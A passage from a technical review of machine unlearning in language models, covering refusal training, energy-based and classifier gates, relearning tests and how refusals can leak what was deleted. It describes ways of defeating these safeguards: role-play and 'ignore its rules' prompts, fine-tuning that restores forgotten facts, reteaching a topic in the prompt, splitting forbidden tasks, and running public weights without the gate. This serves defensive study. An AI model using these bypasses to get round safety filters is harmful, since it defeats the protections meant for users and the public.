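Chen and colleagues use the term *honest ignorance* for a similar goal. The model should decline questions about forgotten people but still answer other questions, and a forced-choice test should give no clue to the forgotten answers. The right option should not consistently come first or last.

Their models process pictures as well as text, and had learned profiles of fictitious people with photographs of their faces. The training has three parts, which the researchers run together:

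- The part that forgets applies an NPO-style loss to the answer alone. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it lowers the probability of "Jasper Norwood" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
- The part that refuses uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. A prompt tells the teacher that it has no information about the person and should say so. The model in training writes its own replies, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.
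- The part that preserves other knowledge uses the same frozen copy, but gives it the correct answers to questions about people in the retain set.

The teacher still knows the forgotten answers, which creates a problem. If the model in training has already written "Jasper", the teacher is likely to continue with "Norwood" despite its instructions, and would teach the answer again. The researchers therefore remove the answer's tokens from the teacher's predictions:

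p̃(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u) if v is allowed, and p̃(v) = 0 if v is blocked

Here p is the teacher's original probability, and the sum runs over all allowed tokens u. The first token of the answer is always blocked. Each later token is blocked only after the ones before it have appeared, so "Norwood" can still appear elsewhere.

The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions that allowed the model to decline. The altered questions have new wording and changed photographs:

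| Model | Forgotten people, before → after | Altered questions, before → after | Retained people, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49% → 2% | 49% → 8% | 42% → 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% → 5% | 61% → 40% | 60% → 62% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52% → 19% | 42% → 36% | 46% → 42% |

An automated judge scored the refusals at 5 out of 5 for two of the models and at 4.42 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The results on altered questions were much weaker. LLaVA's accuracy fell by only six percentage points, and Qwen3-VL-8B still got 40% right. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered altered questions in its own words, its replies overlapped with the true answers almost as much as before (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35).

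The changed photographs are a likelier cause of this than the new wording alone, since Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 4% in a separate test with reworded questions. If the model has learned to react to particular pictures, a different picture of the same person may not trigger the reaction. This is a failure of recognition, much like a name filter that misses a description of the author.

The two parts of the training also seem less separate than intended. On a true forced-choice test, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64% before unlearning and 16% after the full method. Without the part that teaches forgetting, it scored 50%, as one would expect if it had only learned to refuse. But without the part that teaches refusal, it scored 58%, so the loss designed to remove the answer barely reduced the score unless it was combined with refusal training.

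One possible reason is that the teacher's masked predictions also train the model to avoid the answer. Another is that learning to decline disturbs how the model picks a letter in multiple-choice questions about these people, which would lower the score without erasing the fact. The researchers present the experiment as evidence that each part has a separate effect, but their figures don't fit that claim well.

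### Scores far below chance

Scores of 2% and 5% are so far below the 25% expected from guessing that they could themselves be a sign of surviving knowledge.

Suppose the options for the father's profession are dentist, bus driver, accountant and florist, and the father was a dentist. A method that lowers the probability of the true answer too far might make the model rank "dentist" last every time. The model's score of 0% would look like perfect forgetting, but anyone who could see its probabilities could recover the answer by picking the least likely option. Someone who saw only the replies could remove the option the model chose and ask again, and after three rounds only "dentist" would remain.

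If the four options are equally likely beforehand, the information that the ranking gives away is

I = log₂ 4 + Σ p_r log₂ p_r

where p_r is the share of questions on which the right answer is in place r, and terms with p_r = 0 count as zero. When the answer is always last, the sum is zero and I is 2 bits, which is the whole answer. The model then works like a gate keyed to the answer, because it has to know which option to avoid.

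A model that scores 0% never ranks the correct answer first, but it may not always rank it last. If it places the answer at random among the other ranks, an attacker who rules out the model's first choice only improves their chances of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three.

| Where the right answer is ranked | Forced-choice score | Attacker's best success rate | Information revealed |
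|---|---|---|---|
| Every place equally often | 25% | 25% | 0 bits |
| Never first, otherwise random | 0% | 33% | 0.42 bits |
| Always last | 0% | 100% | 2 bits |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before unlearning | 64% | 64% | 0.71 bits |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after unlearning | 16% | 30% | 0.04 bits |

The scores of 2% and 5% came from tests that let the model decline to answer but counted a refusal as wrong. Chen and colleagues report that 70% of Qwen3-VL-8B's replies to the 120 questions were exactly "I don't know". Refusals therefore explain most of the gap.

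When they made the model choose a letter, the right answer ranked first 19 times, second and third 36 times each, and last 29 times. An even spread would put it in each place 30 times. The model did not consistently rank the answer last, so picking the option it rates least likely works no better than guessing.

Still, chance alone would produce 19 or fewer first places only about 1% of the time, although the spread over all four places is not statistically significant (p = 0.09). When the researchers moved every option through all four positions, accuracy rose to 27.7%, so the shortfall seems to depend on the order of the options and isn't a reliable clue to the answer.

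This check covers only one of the three models. Qwen3-VL-4B had the lowest score, 2%, and probably declined most questions too, but its forced-choice ranking is unknown. It is also unclear whether Qwen3-VL-8B declined or chose wrong answers in another test, where it was right 1.67% of the time after the researchers began its reply with "The correct answer is:". Declining would be harmless, but to pick wrong letters that consistently, the model would need some information about the right ones.

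### Refusing when the model's predictions are weak

*Distinguishable Deletion* takes a different approach. It trains the model to give a measurable sign that a subject has been forgotten, and a short program turns this sign into a refusal. The sign is the *free energy* of the model's prediction at each token:

E = −log Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_v is the model's raw score for token v, before it converts the scores into probabilities. High scores give low energy. Training pushes the energy up on forgotten material and down on retained material:

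L_energy = Σ max(m_f − E, 0)² + Σ max(E − m_r, 0)²

The first sum covers the forget set and the second covers the retain set. The limits m_f and m_r come from the original model's scores, so the developer doesn't have to guess them. Ordinary training on the retain set continues at the same time.

When a user asks a question, the model first writes a reply. The program averages the five highest energies that the model's weights produce for that reply. If the average is above a threshold, the program discards the reply and shows a refusal template instead of having the model write a refusal.

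A summary of *Distinguishable Deletion* for general readers says the aim is to make predictions so even that writing resembles drawing random words from a dictionary. Free energy doesn't quite measure this evenness. If every raw score fell by 10, the energy would rise by 10, but the probabilities wouldn't change, so the right answer would be as likely as before. A model could therefore in principle satisfy the forget-set penalty without forgetting anything.

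Training lowered the average probability of reworded true answers to 0.3% in a model with 3 billion weights that had to forget 20 of the invented authors. In a test with ten authors, the energy of every forgotten example was on one side of the threshold and that of every retained example was on the other, with a clear gap between the two groups. In an 8-billion-weight model, the program detected every question about the forgotten authors, even after the researchers added prompts designed to defeat it.

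The method did better than the others compared here, but separating one set of invented authors from another is easier than separating a hazardous field from ordinary science. On hazardous biology, the method reduced accuracy to 25.7%, close to guessing, but it also lowered the score on a broad general test from 58.5% to 52.6%.

The wording is also misleading if the training worked. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the system replied that it couldn't comment "due to usage restrictions", which implies that the model still contained the answer.

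### Refusals on neighbouring questions

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, measured how often a trained refusal spreads to questions the model should still answer. Their method, *JensUn*, trains the model to reply "No idea" to forgotten questions and to keep its original predictions on retained ones. It measures the distance between two sets of predictions P and Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

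JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ordinary "I don't know" training minimises KL directly. If the model initially gives a refusal token probability q, the sizes of the two training signals on its raw scores are

KL: 2(1 − q)
JSD: q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q)

With q = 0.001, the KL signal is 2.0 and the JSD signal is 0.007, about 290 times weaker. KL training therefore changes the model abruptly at the start, before the retain set can counteract the damage, while JensUn changes it more gradually.

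The researchers tested a model with 3 billion weights on 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The model had learned these facts in its original training. The researchers asked each question in many ways and counted the answer as forgotten only if the model never gave it. The model answered 76% of the questions correctly at least once before JensUn and none of them afterwards. Giving it the first letters of the answer as a hint didn't help.

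They then asked 400 questions about related subjects, each in ten wordings. The model gave a refusal in 3.4% of its replies and a string of repeated refusal words in another 0.8%, for a total of 4.2%. The rate depended on the subject:

| Subject of the neighbouring questions | Refusals and repeated refusal words |
|---|---|
| Space missions | 0.5% |
| Eruptions and earthquakes | 0.9% |
| Subjects close to the Salem witch trials | 2.8% |
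| Subjects close to the Cod Wars | 9.0% |

For 88% of the questions, the model refused none of the wordings. These are good results, but the 400 questions came from the retain set, which the model had trained on. Refusals could be more common on neighbouring subjects outside that set. On 100 new questions about such subjects, accuracy fell from 60% to 56%, which could reflect some extra refusals but not many.

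Forgetting whole people did more damage to related knowledge. When Singh and colleagues made another model forget ten celebrities, its accuracy on neighbouring questions fell from about 60% to 41–42%. A famous person is connected to many other facts, so it is harder to separate what the model should forget from what it should keep.

### Which methods faced relearning tests

To test for relearning, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on general facts or on the retained neighbouring facts, neither of which contained the forgotten answers. The table gives the share of forgotten questions that each model could answer in at least one wording:

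| Method | After unlearning | After training on general facts | After training on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| Refusal training with KL | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The KL row shows that ordinary refusal training is easily reversed, even when nobody supplies the missing answers. JensUn's result depended on long training. With half as many unlearning steps, training on neighbouring facts brought its score back to 23%, about the same as RMU's.

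The researchers also ran a harder test, similar in design to Deeb and Roger's. They retrained a JensUn model on the forgotten questions about two of the events and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Deeb and Roger saw far more recovery with every method they tried, so this result is much stronger evidence of removal.

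The result is also puzzling because JensUn only teaches a refusal, and its formula doesn't include the true answer. The model may have lost the facts, or it may have such a firm habit of saying "No idea" that retraining on other questions doesn't break it. Both give wrong answers, so we can't tell from the score which happened. A forced-choice test after the retraining would help.

*Distinguishable Deletion* tested relearning by training once through the forget set itself. On the Harry Potter books, it scored models from 0 to 100 for continuing passages word for word and for answering factual questions:

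| Method | Passages, before → after relearning | Facts, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 10 → 69 | 13 → 46 |
| RMU | 5 → 42 | 19 → 36 |
| Energy training | 0 → 13 | 0 → 16 |

The energy method did best, but these figures are weak evidence of removal without a retrained baseline. In a similar test on the invented authors, the average probability of reworded true answers rose only from 0.3% to 2.7%, and the system kept refusing.

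No one has run a relearning test on the two methods that come closest to combining forgetting with a refusal in the model's own words. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study relearning, so nobody knows whether ReVa's refusals, or the RMU erasure beneath them, would survive further training. Chen and colleagues tried adversarial prompts but did not retrain their models. Chen and colleagues' profiles would suit Deeb and Roger's test, run with and without the option to decline. Even a good result would need to be repeated on facts from a model's original training.

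## Gates outside the model and what refusals reveal

A developer who wants both forgetting and refusal can use a separate classifier for the refusals. It checks each request and declines those about a forgotten subject, so the language model needs no information about that subject. The earlier proof that a gate need not preserve the answers relied on this arrangement.

### From request to reply

Suppose a user asks such a system what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living.

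1. The request goes to the classifier before it reaches the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, use a small language model that they fine-tuned to tell questions about the forget set from other questions. It estimates the probability p that the request belongs to the forget set.
2. A short program compares p with a threshold τ. The developer chooses τ in advance, using a separate set of questions, to keep both missed questions and false alarms low.
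3. If p is at least τ, the program returns a fixed refusal and the model never receives the request. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.
4. A second classifier can read the answer before the user sees it. This helps with questions that avoid the author's name but lead to an answer that contains it.

Without the optional fourth step, the rule is

reply(x) = refusal if p(x) ≥ τ, and M(x) otherwise

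where x is the request and M(x) is the model's ordinary answer.

The developer can add another author by changing only the classifier. This takes much less computation than retraining and can't damage the model's other abilities, although false alarms still block some good answers. Building the gate also takes no more computation for a larger model. Liu and colleagues tested their method on 100 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion weights.

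Companies already use gates like this to block dangerous requests to models that have not forgotten anything. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a version for Anthropic's Claude in which one classifier checks requests and another checks replies. This system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and needed 23.7% more computation. The newer production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe for the first check and a probe combined with an external classifier for the second.

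A probe adds little computation because it uses activity the model already computes, but a gate with a probe is only partly outside the model. The probe works only if dangerous requests produce different activity from harmless ones, so the model's weights must retain some information about the topic. This may not be a serious obstacle to combining probes with forgetting, since Rathi and Radford's probes could still recognise medical words in models that had learned almost no medicine.

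### Recognising a subject without knowing the answers

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tested simple filters on a Llama 2 model that had learned the invented authors' profiles. Telling the model in its prompt to forget the authors did not change its replies at all. Filtering the output worked much better. The table shows how often the system declined questions about forgotten authors and how often it correctly answered questions about the others:

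| Filter | Declined, 2 authors forgotten | Answered, 2 authors forgotten | Declined, 20 authors forgotten | Answered, 20 authors forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given the names | 95% | 99.8% | 92% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary Llama 2, given the names | 83% | 75% | 93% | 21% |
| Classifier trained on Llama 2's activity | 97% | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| Search for the names | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

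The name search's success reflects the design of the benchmark more than the strength of filters, because nearly every question contains one author's full name, which real users would often misspell or leave out. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it wrote the profiles. A hospital whose model had learned patients' records could hardly send the model's output to another company for checking.

In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) built a gate that depends less on exact wording. It sorts the forget set into clusters of similar examples, and a language model writes a short refusal rule for each cluster. The gate converts each request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far the embedding is from the centres of the nearest clusters. Requests far from these centres go straight to the model. For the rest, the gate uses a language model to check whether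 any of the nearest clusters' rules applies.

This gate declined 92.5% of questions about the 20 authors to be forgotten and 0.6% of questions about the other 180. An ordinary Llama 3 model that had never seen the profiles applied the rules. This is good evidence that a gate can recognise a subject without having learned the answers, although the written rules might contain some of the facts.

Pan and Wang also tested a trained classifier similar to Thaker and colleagues'. It caught every original question about the 20 authors and 92% of reworded ones, but only 11.5% of the same questions in Portuguese. It had apparently learned what the English questions looked like. Pan and Wang's own gate still caught 92.5% in Portuguese, because its embeddings represent similar meanings similarly across languages. Two common tricks, asking the model to play an unrestricted character and telling it to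 ignore its rules, did not help users get past the gate either, but these are fairly easy tests because they leave the question undisguised.

Gates can also work for whole fields. For hazardous biology, Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on synthetic questions instead of the real test questions. Their system reduced a model's score on the test from 64.2% to 24.7%, about what guessing would give, without changing its general-knowledge score.

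### What the gate itself keeps

A gate outside the model may still hold more than topic information. To stop a model from reproducing a Harry Potter novel, Liu and colleagues bought the e-book and trained their gate, a classifier, on its entire text. A company that used this method after a publisher demanded it delete the book would have to explain why it had trained a second model on it. A classifier that only sorts text may retain little of its training data, but someone would have to test this.

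The gate in *REDaCT*, which is for models that write out their reasoning, has a similar problem. Its detector reads the reasoning one sentence at a time, along with the prompt and up to two earlier sentences, and flags any sentence that reveals something about the forget set. Its training examples include sentences that leak the forgotten facts. If the detector learned to flag "dentist" but not "bus driver" after Hsiao Yun-Hwa's name, the gate would be keyed to the answer and would reveal the father's profession.

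Pan and Wang discard the forget set once they have the rules and cluster centres, and they write that nobody can recover the original examples from these. That is plausible when each centre averages many examples. But they also tried up to 40 clusters on a forget set of 40 examples. With 40 clusters, each centre could be the embedding of a single example, with no averaging to hide its content.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by building the gate from names or synthetic questions alone. The developer also has to keep the gate up to date and secure, since it is now the only place that lists everything the company promised to forget.

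### When the classifier can be left off

Thaker and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, tested gates on models that still had all the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. Both groups assume that users can reach the model only through a company's interface. Pan and Wang also acknowledge that their gate suppresses knowledge still in the weights. Yoon and colleagues therefore classify such gates as external filters rather than unlearning.

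If the weights are public, anyone can download the model and run it without the classifier. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning as a security measure, concludes that guarantees based on suppressed behaviour dissolve once an attacker has access to the weights. A gate is therefore no substitute for removal, but the two work well together:

| What the model has | Reply with the gate | Reply without the gate |
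|---|---|---|
| The facts are in its weights | Refusal | The real answer |
| The facts are gone | Refusal | An invented answer or "I don't know" |
| The facts are gone, but the user supplies them | Refusal, if the gate recognises the subject | An answer based on what the user supplied |

Thaker and colleagues argue that removal matters less for privacy than people assume. If a company published the weights before the deletion request, no one can recall the copies of the old model already in circulation. If it never published them, outsiders see only the model's replies, which a filter can control as well as fine-tuning can.

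This leaves out a company that runs a model privately at first and publishes the weights later. Deletion requests that arrive before publication are worth carrying out in the weights, because no outside copies exist yet. Thieves may also steal weights that a company meant to keep private. A person who asks for deletion may be legally entitled to more than having the model withhold the information, although Thaker and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody has shown that fine-tuning meets the legal requirements either.

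If a company does remove the facts from its model, an external gate has an advantage over a trained refusal, because the company can publish the weights and keep the gate on its own servers. If removing the facts gives the same result as retraining without them, the published model won't have been trained to refuse questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, so it will contain no record of the removal request.

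### Teaching the subject again in the prompt

Erasing the facts also doesn't stop a user from supplying them. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect forgetting is therefore inadequate for enforcing rules about content.

They imagine a developer who doesn't want a model to reason about tigers. The model knows that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developer makes it forget tigers completely, but it still has to know what "big", "striped" and "cat" mean to reason about zebras and house cats. A user can now define a tiger in the prompt, under that name or another, and ask questions about it. The model can answer, and it has no basis for refusing because it has forgotten that tigers were off limits.

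In symbols, the user looks for some added text c such that

M′(c + x) ≈ M(x)

where x is the question, M is the original model and M′ is the model after unlearning. A better unlearning method can't solve this, because a model that never read about tigers could learn the definition from the prompt in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need a filter that keeps watching for attempts to bring the subject back.

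The filter would need more than the word "tiger", since a user can write "big striped cat" instead. It has to recognise the definition, which is part of what the developer erased from the model, but it doesn't need information about how tigers hunt or where they live. A rule about content therefore requires some knowledge of the subject to remain in the system, but this can be much less than the model originally had, and it can be stored outside the model.

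Shumailov and colleagues offer an argument and invented examples, but no experiment. Later tests by O'Brien and colleagues support their main premise, because models that had never learned dangerous biology could use it when the prompt included a paper's abstract.

The best reply is that a user who can teach the model a subject already has the information. For personal and copyrighted material, there may then be nothing left to protect. If somebody pastes in a profile of Hsiao Yun-Hwa and asks about Hsiao's father, a useful assistant should read the profile and answer. Shumailov and colleagues accept this limit on their argument and explicitly exclude privacy from it.

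Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, treat using supplied facts as an ability that unlearning should preserve. They gave models questions about forgotten authors together with text that contained the answers. All six unlearning methods they tested made the models worse at this task, with losses of 15.5% to 100% in the smaller of the two models. They then modified three of the methods by adding a training term that rewards the model for answering as the original model did when the facts are in the prompt. With RMU, one of the three, this raised the score from below 0.05 to 0.99 out of 1. Across the three methods, scores without the supplied text changed by only two or three percentage points on average.

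The low RMU score also contradicts Shumailov and colleagues' expectation that reteaching would be an even bigger problem after imperfect unlearning than after perfect unlearning. RMU left the model unable to use a passage that a model retrained without the authors could probably have used. When asked how one author used Kuwait in his books, the RMU model repeated a meaningless syllable, although the answer was in the prompt. Some imperfect methods therefore act as crude gates inside the model, though they produce nonsense instead of a refusal.

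For hazards, the reply is only partly convincing. Forgetting still helps if the details are hard to find, because the user has to obtain them first. It helps less if the pieces are harmless and public, and the difficult part is putting them together. A user may also have a technical document they don't understand and want the model to explain the steps. And if the model can search the web, it may find the missing information itself. Those cases need a gate, although Shumailov and colleagues warn that filters have limits too, since a user may be able to split a forbidden task into questions that each look innocent.

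### The Streisand effect

A gate or a trained refusal can also draw attention to what it protects. This is called the *Streisand effect*, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) reports a version of it in image classifiers.

One of their tasks was to make a model forget 100 photographs of a celebrity while still recognising that person in others. A model retrained without the 100 photographs misidentified 15.3% of them. Deleting the celebrity's name from the possible answers raised the error rate on them to 100%, far higher than would be expected for ordinary unseen photographs of that person.

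Another method trained the model further on the forgotten images with random labels. Afterwards, its predictions for those images were spread almost evenly over all the possible labels. A retrained model is less confident about images it has never seen than about its training images, but its predictions for them are not spread evenly. Golatkar and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees the model's confidence might therefore learn more from this model than from the original about which images were deleted.

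They define successful forgetting in a way that covers refusals as well. Let f be anything an attacker might measure, such as whether the system refuses a question. For perfect forgetting, f should have the same distribution for the system after deletion as for a comparison system made without the forgotten data. They also prove that the difference in any such measurement is at most the difference between the systems themselves:

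KL(f after deletion ‖ f in comparison) ≤ KL(system after deletion ‖ comparison system)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the system refuses a question with probability p and the comparison system with probability q, the left side is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the system refuses questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa 95% of the time, while a comparison model that was never trained on the author refuses them 1% of the time. The two must then differ by at least about 6 bits, even if the system has lost every fact about the author. If the comparison model refuses half the time, this minimum falls to 0.7 bits. If it also refuses 95% of the time, the minimum is zero, and the refusals don't distinguish the two.

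This calculation shows why a distinctive refusal differs from the retrained baseline. It also suggests a remedy, because the definition lets the developer modify the comparison system in any way that doesn't depend on the forgotten data. A rule to decline questions about all private individuals qualifies because the developer could have written it without knowing who would ask for deletion, but a rule about Hsiao Yun-Hwa doesn't. Rewording the refusal to match the model's ordinary "I don't know" isn't enough if the model usually guesses about strangers.

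Some gates avoid refusals for this reason. Liu and colleagues note that a fixed refusal would satisfy their safety goals but not their definition of unlearning. When their classifier flags a request, the system slightly corrupts the numbers that represent its words and still passes the request to the model. On questions about the invented authors, the resulting answers were statistically almost indistinguishable from a retrained model's. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method with a similar aim that changes the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. Both methods hide the deletion better than a refusal does, but they will also make up answers, as a model that had never learned the material would.

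Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that refusals alone can disclose which entities a model was made to forget. This makes Thaker and colleagues' view too reassuring. They doubt that such close imitation of a retrained model matters in practice, because an outsider can't normally compare the system with one.

### A private person and a public hazard

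How much this matters depends on whether the removal is a secret. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that a developer has made to forget a patient's HIV treatment. Oddly refusing a question that links the patient with HIV could reveal the connection without giving any details. Refusing a question about two companies could likewise hint at a confidential takeover. Even when the forgotten facts are dull, a person who asked for deletion may not want others to know that anything was deleted.

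Most people expect an assistant to decline questions about making biological weapons, and many developers say openly that theirs will. An attacker therefore learns little from a refusal to discuss anthrax, and the refusal embarrasses no one. A clear refusal also helps a student or vaccine researcher who asked a legitimate question understand why it went unanswered, so the developer doesn't need to make the model act as if it had never read about anthrax.

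A very precise hazard gate can still reveal too much, as the chemical pairs showed. Shumailov and colleagues make the same point about refusing a particular chemical recipe.

Hazards and private people therefore call for different replies. For a hazard, the system can say that it doesn't help with the subject, which is true whether or not the model still has the knowledge. For a private person, the safest reply is one the system would also give about any stranger, such as "I don't know". If the model still stores the father's profession, a gate in front of it can avoid drawing attention to Hsiao Yun-Hwa only by giving a false reason for not answering.
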